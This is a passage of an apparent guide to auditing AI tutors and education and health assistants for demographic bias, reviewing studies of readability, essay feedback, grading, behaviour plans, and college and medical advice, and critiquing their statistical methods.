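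Income had the most consistent effect. Gupta and colleagues report effect sizes from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, so unlike MAB it grows with the gap. At the low end, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the entrance exam problems averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. Individual explanations varied by about two grades, so the gap of 0.43 grades gives a d of roughly 0.21. With an effect this size, a random explanation for a high-income student would have a higher grade level than one for a low-income student about 56% of the time. The 0.81 effect comes from the choice of difficulty levels, in a version where the model played the student instead of the teacher. The paper's full results include a larger effect, 1.11, for the American profiles in that version.

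The detailed results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that income mattered in every model and context. In GPT-OSS 20B, income significantly affected explanations of MATH-50 problems for Indian students. On the entrance exam problems, and on MATH-50 with American profiles, no income group differed from that model's average by more than 0.05 grade levels.

College and disability also had effects in several models. Qwen's explanations of the entrance exam problems averaged grade 12.97 for students at Ivy League universities and 11.82 for those at community colleges. GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.33 for able-bodied American students and 10.57 for disabled ones. GPT-OSS 20B, by contrast, wrote slightly more complex explanations for disabled students.

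After correction for the large number of comparisons, caste, race, gender and type of school made no significant difference in most conditions. Overall, 209 of 928 comparisons remained significant. One exception was GPT-4o's explanations of MATH-50 problems, which averaged grade level 9.79 for white students and 9.15 for partly Hispanic students. The researchers suggest that caste acts indirectly, through traits such as college and income. This experiment can't confirm that, because the profiles state college and income outright, though it may well be true of Indian society.

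The claim about the language of schooling also needs caution. The paper states that in the Indian test, the most complex tenth of MATH-50 explanations all went to students from English-medium schools. But its list of top-scoring explanations includes some given to students schooled in Hindi or a regional language, and two of these have Qwen's highest scores. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between the two kinds of schooling was not significant.

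The headline result is a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. Gaps between extreme profiles are fragile, because each profile has few answers and the ends of a long list partly reflect luck. An additional experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using Indian profiles and entrance exam problems, gives sturdier averages, each based on more than 570 explanations:

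| | No disability | Disability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 | 0.63 |
| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 | 0.78 |
| Difference | 0.68 | 0.83 | |

Low income and disability together lower the score from 11.33 to 9.87, a gap of 1.46 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues describe such gaps as non-additive, meaning that the combined effect of the disadvantages is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Low income alone lowers the score by 0.68 and disability alone by 0.63, for a sum of 1.31, so the combination adds only 0.15. For college and income, the combined gap is smaller than the sum. Moving from an Indian Institute of Technology, the most selective type of engineering college, to a state college lowers the score by 0.38 for high-income students, and low income lowers it by 0.92 at the elite institutes. The sum is 1.30, but the measured gap between the two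 extremes is 1.15. A test of one trait therefore understates what a student with several disadvantages faces, but the effects in these figures are roughly additive, so a tester who measured each trait separately could have predicted most of the total.

The results also can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, even though both papers use the names MAB and MDB. Gupta and colleagues tabulate plain distances from the overall average, in grade levels or difficulty levels. For example, the 1.07 listed for Ivy League students in Qwen is 12.97 minus the overall average of 11.90.

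### What a lower grade level means

All these differences in written explanations rest on readability formulas, which have the same limits as the Flesch scale discussed above. The three formulas are:

- Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59
- Gunning Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)
- Coleman–Liau = 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8

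The Flesch–Kincaid, Gunning Fog and Coleman–Liau formulas don't take the subject matter into account. Splitting every sentence of a six-sentence, 120-word explanation in two, without changing a word, cuts the average sentence from 20 words to 10. Flesch–Kincaid then drops by 3.9 grades, Gunning Fog by 4.0 and Coleman–Liau by about 1.5, an average of 3.1. That is more than the 2.55 grades between the extreme profiles, yet the student has lost nothing, and many students would find the new version clearer.

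A test based on readability can just as easily miss a real difference, such as the one between Greg's answer and Jamal's. If a tutor deletes half the steps of a solution and the remaining sentences are as long as before, the grade level stays about the same.

Sometimes the same edit can both help and harm a student. If the tutor replaces "discriminant", which has four syllables, with "the part under the root", the reading-level score tends to fall. A student who is lost may welcome the plainer phrase, but the exam may use the technical term, and a student who has never seen it will then be stuck.

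The scores are even less reliable for maths, because the formulas were made for prose and a program needs a rule for counting equations. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, individual explanations scored from grade 1 to grade 31, which is above any school grade. GPT-OSS 20B's explanations of Indian engineering entrance problems averaged grade 7, which is too low for the physics involved. Weissburg and colleagues had already noted that the complexity of the language in maths does not track the difficulty of the content, so for maths they used only the choice between problems of known difficulty.

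Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's explanations of the same physics problem, which differ in ways their scores don't capture. The problem asks for the phase angle between current and voltage when a lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. Qwen's explanation for a high-income, able-bodied city student at an Indian Institute of Technology scored 18.66. Its explanation for a low-income, disabled rural student from one of the Scheduled Tribes, at a state college, scored 8.42.

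Both explanations mistakenly subtract 100 from 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The two voltages in such a circuit don't simply add up, and the correct value is about 173 volts. The high-scoring explanation still reaches the right angle, 60 degrees, because that calculation doesn't need the capacitor's voltage. Both had the same length limit, but the low-scoring explanation used most of its space on basic concepts and, as printed, ends at the mistaken step without giving an answer. The missing answer would be a quality gap even if the two texts had the same grade level.

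The test in which models choose between ready-made maths problems does not rely on readability formulas. In the American version with the model as teacher, Qwen picked problems with an average difficulty of 2.19 out of 5 for high-income students and 1.38 for low-income ones. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than a difference in sentence length, because a student who practises on easier problems may be unprepared for the exam. However, the test measures what the model assumes about a student, not how well it explains. Any two models agreed on the level for a given profile little more often than chance, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

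Gupta and colleagues don't claim that any level of complexity teaches best, and they acknowledge that simpler English may help students who are less fluent in it. They object that the model infers this need from a label instead of from the student's work. This objection holds even if the simpler text is just as good, but the fault is then an unfounded assumption rather than a difference in quality.

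### How to tell whether an explanation is worse

Checking completeness is the most direct method. Before the test, a teacher lists what a full solution needs. For the opening example, the list would be the discriminant condition, the equation k² − 36 = 0 and both values of k. A scorer then marks which items each explanation contains and whether they are correct. Sentence length doesn't affect the score. If 90% of the explanations for one group mention the discriminant and 75% do for another, the developer knows which step is left out more often for the second group. The method is weaker at judging order, emphasis and tone, since an explanation can contain every step and still confuse or patronise the student.

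Teachers can judge those qualities by comparing two explanations of the same problem without knowing whom the model wrote them for. The tester first has to remove names and other identifying details, such as a mention of the student's village. It helps to ask separately which explanation is clearer and which prepares the student better for the exam, because the answers may differ. Teachers should know what the student has asked for and shown so far, but nothing else about the student, because other details may lead them to make the same guesses as the model.

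Only a trial with students can show whether they learn less. The tester randomly assigns students to read explanations that the model wrote for one profile or another, then gives everyone a changed version of the problem, such as 2x² + kx + 3 = 0. The students don't need to match the profiles if the tester only wants to know which explanation teaches better. A trial with students who do match can test the strongest defence of the simpler explanation, which is that it suits the students it was written for. If students from Hindi-medium schools learn more from the explanation written for them than from the other, its lower grade level is not evidence of worse teaching.

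Such trials are expensive because they need many students. If 60% of students solve the changed problem after one kind of explanation and 55% after the other, the tester needs roughly 1,560 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer can't run a trial that large before every release, but it can check for missing steps every time. In the test plan above, the comparison of names includes 3,000 explanations of solutions but only 30 different requests, so teachers need to write only 30 lists of steps. They could then compare a few hundred pairs of explanations by hand. A student trial makes most sense when the explanations for one group are consistently simpler but contain every step, and teachers still disagree about them.

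## Testing feedback and marks on student work

To test feedback with matched prompts, a tester gives the model the same essay or solution several times, changing only the description of its author, and asks for a mark and comments each time. The tester can compare marks directly because they are numbers, but must first convert comments into something countable.

### How to compare marks and comments

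Suppose a student preparing for an English exam writes a practice essay in favour of banning phones at school. The essay is clear but never answers the strongest objection, that parents need to reach their children. Two teachers agree it deserves 12 out of 20. A tester then gives the essay to an AI tutor ten times, five with a note that the student goes to a private school and five with a note that she goes to a public one.

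The private-school version gets 12, 13, 12, 14 and 13, an average of 12.8. The public-school version gets 14, 13, 14, 15 and 13, an average of 13.8, so the gap is one mark. In a full test, the tester would calculate this gap for each of several hundred essays and average the results. Each request should start a new conversation. Delikoura and colleagues describe an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5's marks for identical writing varied with the student's profile and with the order of the prompts in the conversation.

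The comments differ too. A typical comment to the private-school student is "Your claim is clear, but you never answer parents who need to reach their children," while a typical comment to the public-school student is "What a heartfelt essay! I love the story about your bus ride. Check the spelling of 'definitely'."

Readers who don't know which note the model saw can code such comments by sorting each remark into a category. The first comment contains one piece of praise and one remark about the argument. The second contains two pieces of praise, one spelling correction and nothing about the argument. Two people should code independently, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa shows how well they agree:

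κ = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − p₂),

where p₁ is the share of remarks on which they agree and p₂ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% and chance would produce 40%, κ is 0.83. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Word statistics are cheaper but need many comments. Suppose the word "evidence" appears 120 times in 10,000 words of comments for private-school students and 80 times in 10,000 words for public-school students. The odds are 120/9,880 and 80/9,920, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.41. Its standard error is about √(1/120 + 1/80) = 0.14, which gives a z-score of 2.8, above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. This method can mislead because it measures words as shares of the total. If a model adds 40 words of praise to 40 words of criticism, the share of critical words falls by half, even though the student receives the same criticism.

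A judge model can read the essay and both comments, but not the notes about the school, and choose the comment that would do more to improve the next draft. Here it would probably choose the first. Judge models make errors too, so teachers should check a sample of the choices.

### The Stanford study of essay feedback

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) ran a large test of this kind at Stanford University, described in *Marked Pedagogies*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13, from the public PERSUADE collection. Half of the essays are letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argue that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform.

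The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages of the essay in the way that would "best address the student's needs". The researchers then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation". They used 12 such sentences and also ran the prompt without one, which produced 31,200 sets of comments in total.

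The researchers used a version of the method above that steadies the estimates for rare words to compare the words in the comments. They kept words that differed significantly in more than one model, left out words about the essay topics, and listed the top 20 for each description. The table gives examples from these lists. Its last column shows the percentage of comment words that came from the full list of 20, first with no description and then with the one in that row.

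| Description | Compared with | More common words | Less common words | Share of listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not meet academic standards | Exceeds them | spelling, grammar, unclear | nuanced, compelling, depth | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| English language learner | No description | vocabulary, verb, tense | evidence, reasoning, counterargument | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | No description | easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, vague | 3.3% → 6.6% |
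| Black | White | great, powerful, experience | evidence, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | White | English, family, cultural | evidence, reasoning, counterargument | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | White | respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy | explain, example, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love | nuanced, clarity, grammatical | 5.8% → 10.1% |

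Students described as Black got more praise and encouragement to write from experience, and fewer remarks about claims, evidence and grammar. Students described as Hispanic got corrections to their English, much like English language learners, although nothing in the prompt indicated that they spoke another language. Comments to students described as white more often dealt with evidence and the structure of the argument. For the same essays, students described as high achievers got suggestions to address counterarguments, while those described as low achievers got spelling corrections.

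Some accounts of the study claim more than its word lists show. The Education Week article *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that unmotivated students got more basic edits, but "correct" and "grammatical" were less common in their feedback than in that of motivated students. Tan and colleagues' own discussion includes Black students among those whose English the models treated as doubtful, even though "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common in comments to them.

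The study leaves little doubt that the descriptions changed the comments, but its percentages probably overstate the effect. The researchers chose the 20 words because they were common in the comments for one description, then measured their frequency in those same comments. A tester can avoid this circularity by choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and counting them in comments on the other half. The word lists for race and gender also changed more with the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of their words were the same for both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

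The researchers also replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, and applied the existing word lists to the new comments. Black names raised the share of words from the "Black" list, but names had smaller and less consistent effects than the descriptions, and these effects were often noisy.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested the feedback that six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave on 600 student essays. The prompt presented the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. The researchers converted each set of comments into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19) gave John and Emily significantly different comments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro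 and the two DeepSeek models did not.

The distance between embeddings measures how much comments differ but not which are better, and it can grow merely because a comment addresses the student by name. Du and colleagues therefore also read samples of the comments, and concluded that boys got more support for making their own choices, with phrases such as "you could explore". Their counts for GPT-4o mini are less clear, since the measure of such support was 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for the neutral author.

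### When personal feedback becomes stereotyping

The Hechinger Report, an education news site, presents both sides of the dispute that the Stanford study raised. Encouragement can build confidence, and many educators argue that students engage more when teachers acknowledge their identities and experiences. But Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn". Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to students' identities may be preferable to ignoring identity altogether, provided that platforms disclose how and why they do it, which most do not.

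The legitimacy of adapting feedback to a description of the student depends largely on whether the description gives information about the student's needs that the essay doesn't. An essay already shows how well its author spells and builds an argument. A learning disability label could add, for instance, that the student finds long comments hard to read, whereas the student's race adds no information about their needs.

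The prompt invited the models to personalise their feedback, as the prompts in the explanation tests did. Real prompts may rarely combine such an invitation with a student's race. The Hechinger Report notes that teachers are unlikely to tell a tool a student's race or background. Tan and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that school platforms hold detailed student records, which may reach the model without any action by the teacher, and that models can infer identity from names and writing. Their own experiment with names gives only modest support to the claim about inference. A deployer can easily check whether student records reach the model, because it can see which fields its product puts in the prompt.

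Teachers can also tell an AI tool what a student needs to work on without describing the student's background. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher quoted by Sparks, avoids giving her AI writing coach background on students. She might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five.

The comments written without a description of the student aren't an ideal standard either. Tan told The Hechinger Report that they were rather discouraging and focused on corrections. If so, some of the warmth that Black or female students received may have been an improvement, unless useful criticism disappeared along with the harshness.

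### Tests of marks

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) shows ChatGPT giving a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called its author "White" than when it called the author "Black". This is a single pair of answers, so the difference could be due to chance rather than bias.

UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free online tutoring to American students, ran a larger test in 2024 and found no significant racial difference in the errors of two language models that estimated students' maths scores. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* used transcripts of real sessions with human tutors instead of matched prompts. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read the transcripts and estimated each student's score on a standardised test that runs from 0 to 1,400. The students had taken the real test within a week of the session, so UPchieve could check whether the models' errors differed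 by race. The p-values were 0.88 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 for Claude, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The sample was too small for this to be reassuring. Only 66 sessions met the criteria, and the published statistics imply that the analysis used about 46 of them, in five racial groups. With nine students per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. UPchieve calls the results indicative rather than definitive.

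Its observations about reliability may be more useful. The same prompt about the same session could produce different scores. The models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths, whether or not it was true, which could lower the scores of students whose culture values modesty. They also assessed professionalism and engagement despite being told to consider only maths, and were generally too positive. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more than 90% of students a score of either 0 or 1,400.

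*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference study from April 2026, put clues to the student's identity in the work itself. One set of maths answers mentioned Whole Foods (an upmarket grocery chain), a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Each set had four right answers out of six, so the correct mark was 67%. Eight models graded each set 30 times.

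Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the Dollar General version 10.2 points lower on average, and GPT-4 Turbo marked it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini marked it 1.0 point higher, but this difference was not significant. The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave both versions full marks every time, although a third of the answers were wrong. The abstract gives the overall difference as 1.41 points in favour of the Dollar General version, but the eight results average −1.41, so the minus sign is probably missing.

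Repeating one pair of texts 30 times shows how a model reacts to those texts, not to social class in general. Mentioning quinceañeras also suggests ethnicity as well as class. In the abstract's example, the Whole Foods answer ends in $23.03 and the Dollar General answer in $23.0. If the models saw those versions, a strict grader had a reason to treat them differently. A better test would use many pairs and check automatically that the numbers in each pair match.

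Identity information can also raise marks. *Feedback or Filtering?*, another 2026 conference study, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2 on 652 short texts that adolescents had written during a self-guided programme. The models marked each text out of 100 and explained the mark, first with no information about the writer and then with details such as race, gender identity and religion. Marks were higher with the details, and the increase was largest for Gemini, with an effect size of 1.01.

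The explanations also changed. Coders who did not know which version they were reading found that the explanations emphasized emotional insight when the writer was anonymous, and grammar, structure and clarity when the writer's identity was visible. Agreement between coders was high (kappas of 0.84 and 0.76). In one case, a model's feedback praised a blunt remark for its honesty when the writer was anonymous, but called it disengaged when the identity was visible. However, the study compares work with a visible identity to anonymous work, so the higher marks are not evidence of a gap between groups. Testing for such a gap would require comparing one identity with another.

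*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the writing style of the work instead of giving the model labels. This method suits maths and programming better than essays, because essay markers should partly judge style. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined 12,100 real essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, by speakers of 11 languages. Within every band of English proficiency, the model's scores were systematically higher or lower depending on the writer's first language. The result is relevant to practice because the essays are real, but essays in the same band may still differ in quality.

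### Why a higher mark can be worse

In the invented example, the public-school student got a higher mark but worse feedback than the private-school student. Her essay deserved 12, her tutor gave it 13.8 on average, and the comment never mentioned the missing objection. If the pass mark is 13, she will think she is ready for an exam she would fail. The private-school student's marks were also too high, but only by 0.8, and he learned what to fix.

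Testers should therefore compare a model's marks with those of experienced teachers, as well as with one another. If they looked only for lower marks, they would conclude that the public-school student was favoured. Looking only for gaps would lead them to pass the five models that gave full marks to both sets of maths answers, even though those models served every student equally badly.

Human teachers have similar habits. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white ones, overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them, partly for fear of appearing racist. They suggest that models have learned the same pattern from human writing. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

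Praise does no harm if the comment still includes the correction, so the clearest measure is whether comments identify a known mistake. In the test plan above, each of the four groups of names receives 750 comments on worked answers that contain a known mistake. If the tutor points out the mistake in 92% of comments to one group and 84% of comments to another, the second group misses out on twice as many corrections.

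### AI assistants for teachers

Teachers also use AI to write documents about students, which raises third-person fairness. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed four AI teacher assistants: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a "moderate risk" overall and warned in particular that bias could appear in plans for managing students' behaviour.

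Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Gemini and MagicSchool for a plan for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names suggesting a white student and 50 times with names suggesting a Black student, half of them male and half female. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, with reinforcement for desired behaviour. Kareem's plan mentioned neither reinforcement nor how to respond to aggression.

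*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) quotes Robbie Torney, who led the work, as saying that the plans for students with Black-coded names looked "pretty good" individually. The differences appeared only when he compared the whole samples, which a teacher planning for one student would not do.

Both companies told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the findings, but Google turned off the shortcut that suggested such plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool said that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media on better detection. The quoted plans aren't enough to show who is right, and an immediate response to aggression isn't obviously worse than a calm one. It would be more informative to compare counts, such as the share of plans for each group that include positive reinforcement.

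Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans or progress reports. The organisation's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini for schools reports that Gemini still drafted high-stakes documents, including notices removing a student from school, and gave grades that did not match the teacher's rubric.

### How human tutors compare

Human tutors don't treat all students alike either. *Educator Attention* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,157,970 utterances by 125 tutors in 5,249 online reading sessions. Each session had one tutor and two children from kindergarten to second grade. The researchers used a program to label which child the tutor was addressing, and measured how much of the tutor's attention each child received.

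The weaker reader in a pair received 2.3 percentage points more attention on average, as one would expect from good tutoring. But when a boy was paired with a girl, a weaker boy received 9.1 points more than the girl, while a weaker girl received 1.4 points less than the boy. The boy's advantage averages about 5.2 points across the two cases, the same as the gap the researchers found after accounting for achievement. Weaker Black readers received 8.6 points more than a Black partner, but about the same as a partner who was not Black.

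These figures don't prove that the tutors were biased. The study recorded only what tutors said, so boys may have received more attention because they demanded it. The labels were also only about 73% accurate on a test sample. Amounts of attention can't be compared with word counts or marks to decide whether people or models treat students more equally. To find that out, researchers would have to give teachers the same essays with the same changed descriptions and score their comments in the same way as the models'.

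## Testing advice on study, health and pay

A tester can look for a gap between groups in advice on which college to apply to, whether to see a doctor or what salary to ask for by recording the main recommendation in each answer and comparing how often each group receives each recommendation. This method doesn't require a full answer key, which nobody can write for such questions.

### How to compare recommendations

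Suppose a student with average grades asks an AI tutor what to do after school. The tester sends the question 200 times with a note that the family is wealthy and 200 times with a note that its income is low. A scorer who can't see the notes sorts the answers into four options:

| Main recommendation | Wealthy family | Low-income family |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start work | 5% | 15% |
| 2. Two-year college | 35% | 25% |
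| 3. Local university | 45% | 35% |
| 4. Selective university | 15% | 25% |

If the tester treats the options as scores from 1 to 4, both groups average 2.7 and there seems to be no gap. Yet the tutor is three times as likely to tell low-income students to start work. Total variation distance detects this difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, here (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 2 = 20%. The tutor would have to change its advice to one in five students in either group to give both the same mix. Chance alone produces some distance, so the tester should also measure the distance between two batches of answers to an identical prompt.

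Health advice is harder to compare than salary advice, which is already a number, because a chatbot may suggest a medical test and warn against it in the same paragraph. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients who used a health chatbot, therefore codes recommendations and cautions separately. The chatbot usually brought up the tests and medications itself, so a tester should also count recommendations that the user didn't ask for.

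Most of the experiments below avoid this work by making the model pick a letter or give a number, but this removes the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing clinical models, points out that stereotypes can enter an explanation without changing the final answer, for example as an assumption about whether a patient will follow the treatment.

### When the advice should differ

Some health advice should depend on the patient's sex. For example, a doctor who hears about sudden lower abdominal pain has to consider pregnancy in a young woman but not in a young man.

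Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues at Google (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, gave reviewers pairs of medical questions that differed only in the person's identity or circumstances. The reviewers judged whether the ideal answers should differ before they judged the model's actual answers. Before collecting any answers, a tester can similarly sort the pairs into those that need different advice and those that need the same advice.

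The choice of reviewers affects how much bias a test finds. On one set of 240 questions, health equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of the answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 model, while physicians reported it in 7.8%. Leaving a model to judge whether answers are biased would be worse. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B judged a patient's gender relevant to a diagnosis more often when told to answer as a man than when told to answer as a woman.

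Once the pairs are sorted, two scores proposed by Wang and colleagues summarise the results. Let N be the number of questions on which groups need different answers, R the number of these on which the model draws the right distinction, and W the number of other questions on which it draws a distinction that it shouldn't. Then

difference awareness = R / N, and contextual awareness = R / (R + W).

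If a chatbot draws the right distinction on 80 of 100 questions where sex matters, and an unjustified one on 40 of 100 where it doesn't, it scores 0.80 on difference awareness, and 0.67 of the distinctions it draws are right (80 of 120). A chatbot that gave everybody the same advice would score 0 on difference awareness. A model can also score low because it doesn't know the medical facts. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual part of Wang and colleagues' benchmark for this reason. Testers of health advice can't leave the facts out, but they can ask the model about each fact directly and report those failures separately.

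The same approach works for study advice. If a student has mentioned money, extra information about grants is legitimate adaptation, because a low income affects how the student will pay for college. But income has no bearing on whether the student could succeed at a selective university.

### College and course advice

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested advice about American school students. The researchers wrote 900 short case descriptions covering ten situations, such as college counselling, course placement and selection for gifted programmes. Each description appeared once with the neutral words "a student" and once with each of 14 labels, including "low-income", "affluent", "immigrant" and combinations of race and gender. Six models, instructed to act as an experienced school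 counsellor, answered three questions per version with a single letter each, giving 243,000 answers in total. The researchers converted each letter to a score from 1 to 4. The measure of bias, Δ, is the average score with a label minus the average score for "a student".

Income had the most consistent effect. When the description contained only the label, the models' predictions for life after graduation were 0.59 points lower for low-income students than for "a student", and 0.39 points higher for affluent students. This 0.98-point gap is about a third of the scale's range. In college counselling the gap was 0.89. Results for working-class students were similar to those for low-income students, and the models also expected both groups' parents to be less involved with the school.

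The effects of race were more mixed. Asian students got more ambitious college recommendations than the neutral "a student", and so did African American girls (Δ = +0.37), although human teachers tend to underestimate Black students. Hispanic boys got lower scores for extracurricular activities and gifted programmes. Of 756 combinations of label, situation and level of detail, 111 differed significantly from the neutral version after correction for multiple tests.

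The researchers also varied how much they told the model about the student. Some descriptions were vague, calling the student hardworking and engaged, or inconsistent and sometimes disengaged. Others gave concrete facts, such as a grade average of 2.8 out of 4 and 88% attendance. The average size of Δ, ignoring its sign, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones. For the income labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 when the description also included average grades. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fill in missing information with what they associate with the group.

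Δ compares each group with an unlabelled student, so the nearly threefold difference between vague and concrete descriptions is less clear evidence about gaps between groups than it seems. When the vague description was negative, almost every label raised the score. In decisions about gifted programmes, for example, Δ was +0.56 for African American boys and +0.52 for Asian girls. Both count as large biases, but the two groups differ by only 0.04. The result for income is more convincing, because the low-income and affluent labels moved the scores in opposite directions.

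This also affects how to read the result for DeepSeek Reasoner, the main exception. It kept an average Δ of +0.29 even when it was shown average grades, while the other models moved towards zero. That could be a lasting gap between groups, or the model may have favoured any student with a label. It favoured white students too, so the second explanation accounts for at least part of the result.

Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 had the smallest biases, with a significant average difference for only one of the 14 labels, working-class. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest income effects in both directions, rating low-income and working-class students lowest and affluent students highest. This is a reason to prefer GPT-5.2 to Grok 4.1 Fast for a college-advice tool, but the ranking may not hold for other tasks. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten bias tests on ten models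 and concludes that the tests generally detect bias but differ on which models are worst.

The prompts described the student to a counsellor, so the model assessed the student rather than answering them as a user. To test a tutor for first-person fairness, a developer would have to rewrite the cases in the student's own voice.

### Why testers need both vague and detailed prompts

If a tester used only detailed prompts, the tutor could pass while giving unequal advice to new users who type one line, whereas using only vague prompts would exaggerate the gap for students whose grades and goals the tutor already has in memory. A single average over both kinds of prompt wouldn't describe either group of users. For example, if the gap between rich and poor students is 0.90 points with one-line questions and 0.10 with detailed ones, and 30% of real questions are one-liners, the average gap is 0.3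 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34.

Adding detail to a description can also reverse the direction of a difference. One counselling question was whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. The models' answers attributed the problems to lack of effort more for immigrant students than for "a student" when the description was vague but positive (Δ = −0.25), and less when it gave average grades and attendance (Δ = +0.30). Two testers using different descriptions could therefore report opposite biases in the same models.

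The finding suggests a fairly easy fix, which is for the tutor to ask about grades, interests and plans before it gives advice. Adamczyk and colleagues recommend designing educational systems this way, but note that somebody still has to test whether it works in practice. It probably works less well for students who skip the questions, so the tester should include a version in which the student doesn't answer.

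### Health advice

One of the largest health tests, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises its design. Nine models read 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social background but not the symptoms, and produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared the answers with physicians' decisions and with a version that had no label. The physicians' decisions are a useful baseline because more treatment isn't always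 better, and an unnecessary procedure can harm the patient.

A newer experiment by some of the same researchers found a gap in the other direction. For *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and gave 12 models 34 versions of each. The models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, giving 2.04 million answers. They recommended a mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women than for a patient with no label, and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. These differences were largest in ambiguous cases and smaller in cases with clearer diagnostic information, much like the differences in college advice.

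It isn't obvious who got the worse advice, because a referral could help a dizzy patient or could mean that the model had wrongly dismissed a physical cause. To find out, a tester needs clinicians to mark which cases call for a referral. The two experiments also used different cases and models, so they don't show why the direction changed.

Other recent tests found no clear gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* covers 17 models, some in several settings, and varies the patient's race and sex through labels or names. None of the 1,386 comparisons in its larger experiment stayed significant after correction. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in estimated pain was 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results are less certain, partly because in 9 of 17 configurations the model offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the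 time, so it could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

In the pilot for that audit, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied the number every time, and the other two copied it in most answers. The test could therefore find almost no difference in ratings, whatever the models associated with the patient's race, so the researchers removed the self-ratings before the main experiment. A tester should check that the prompt allows the advice to vary before treating equal advice as evidence of equal treatment.

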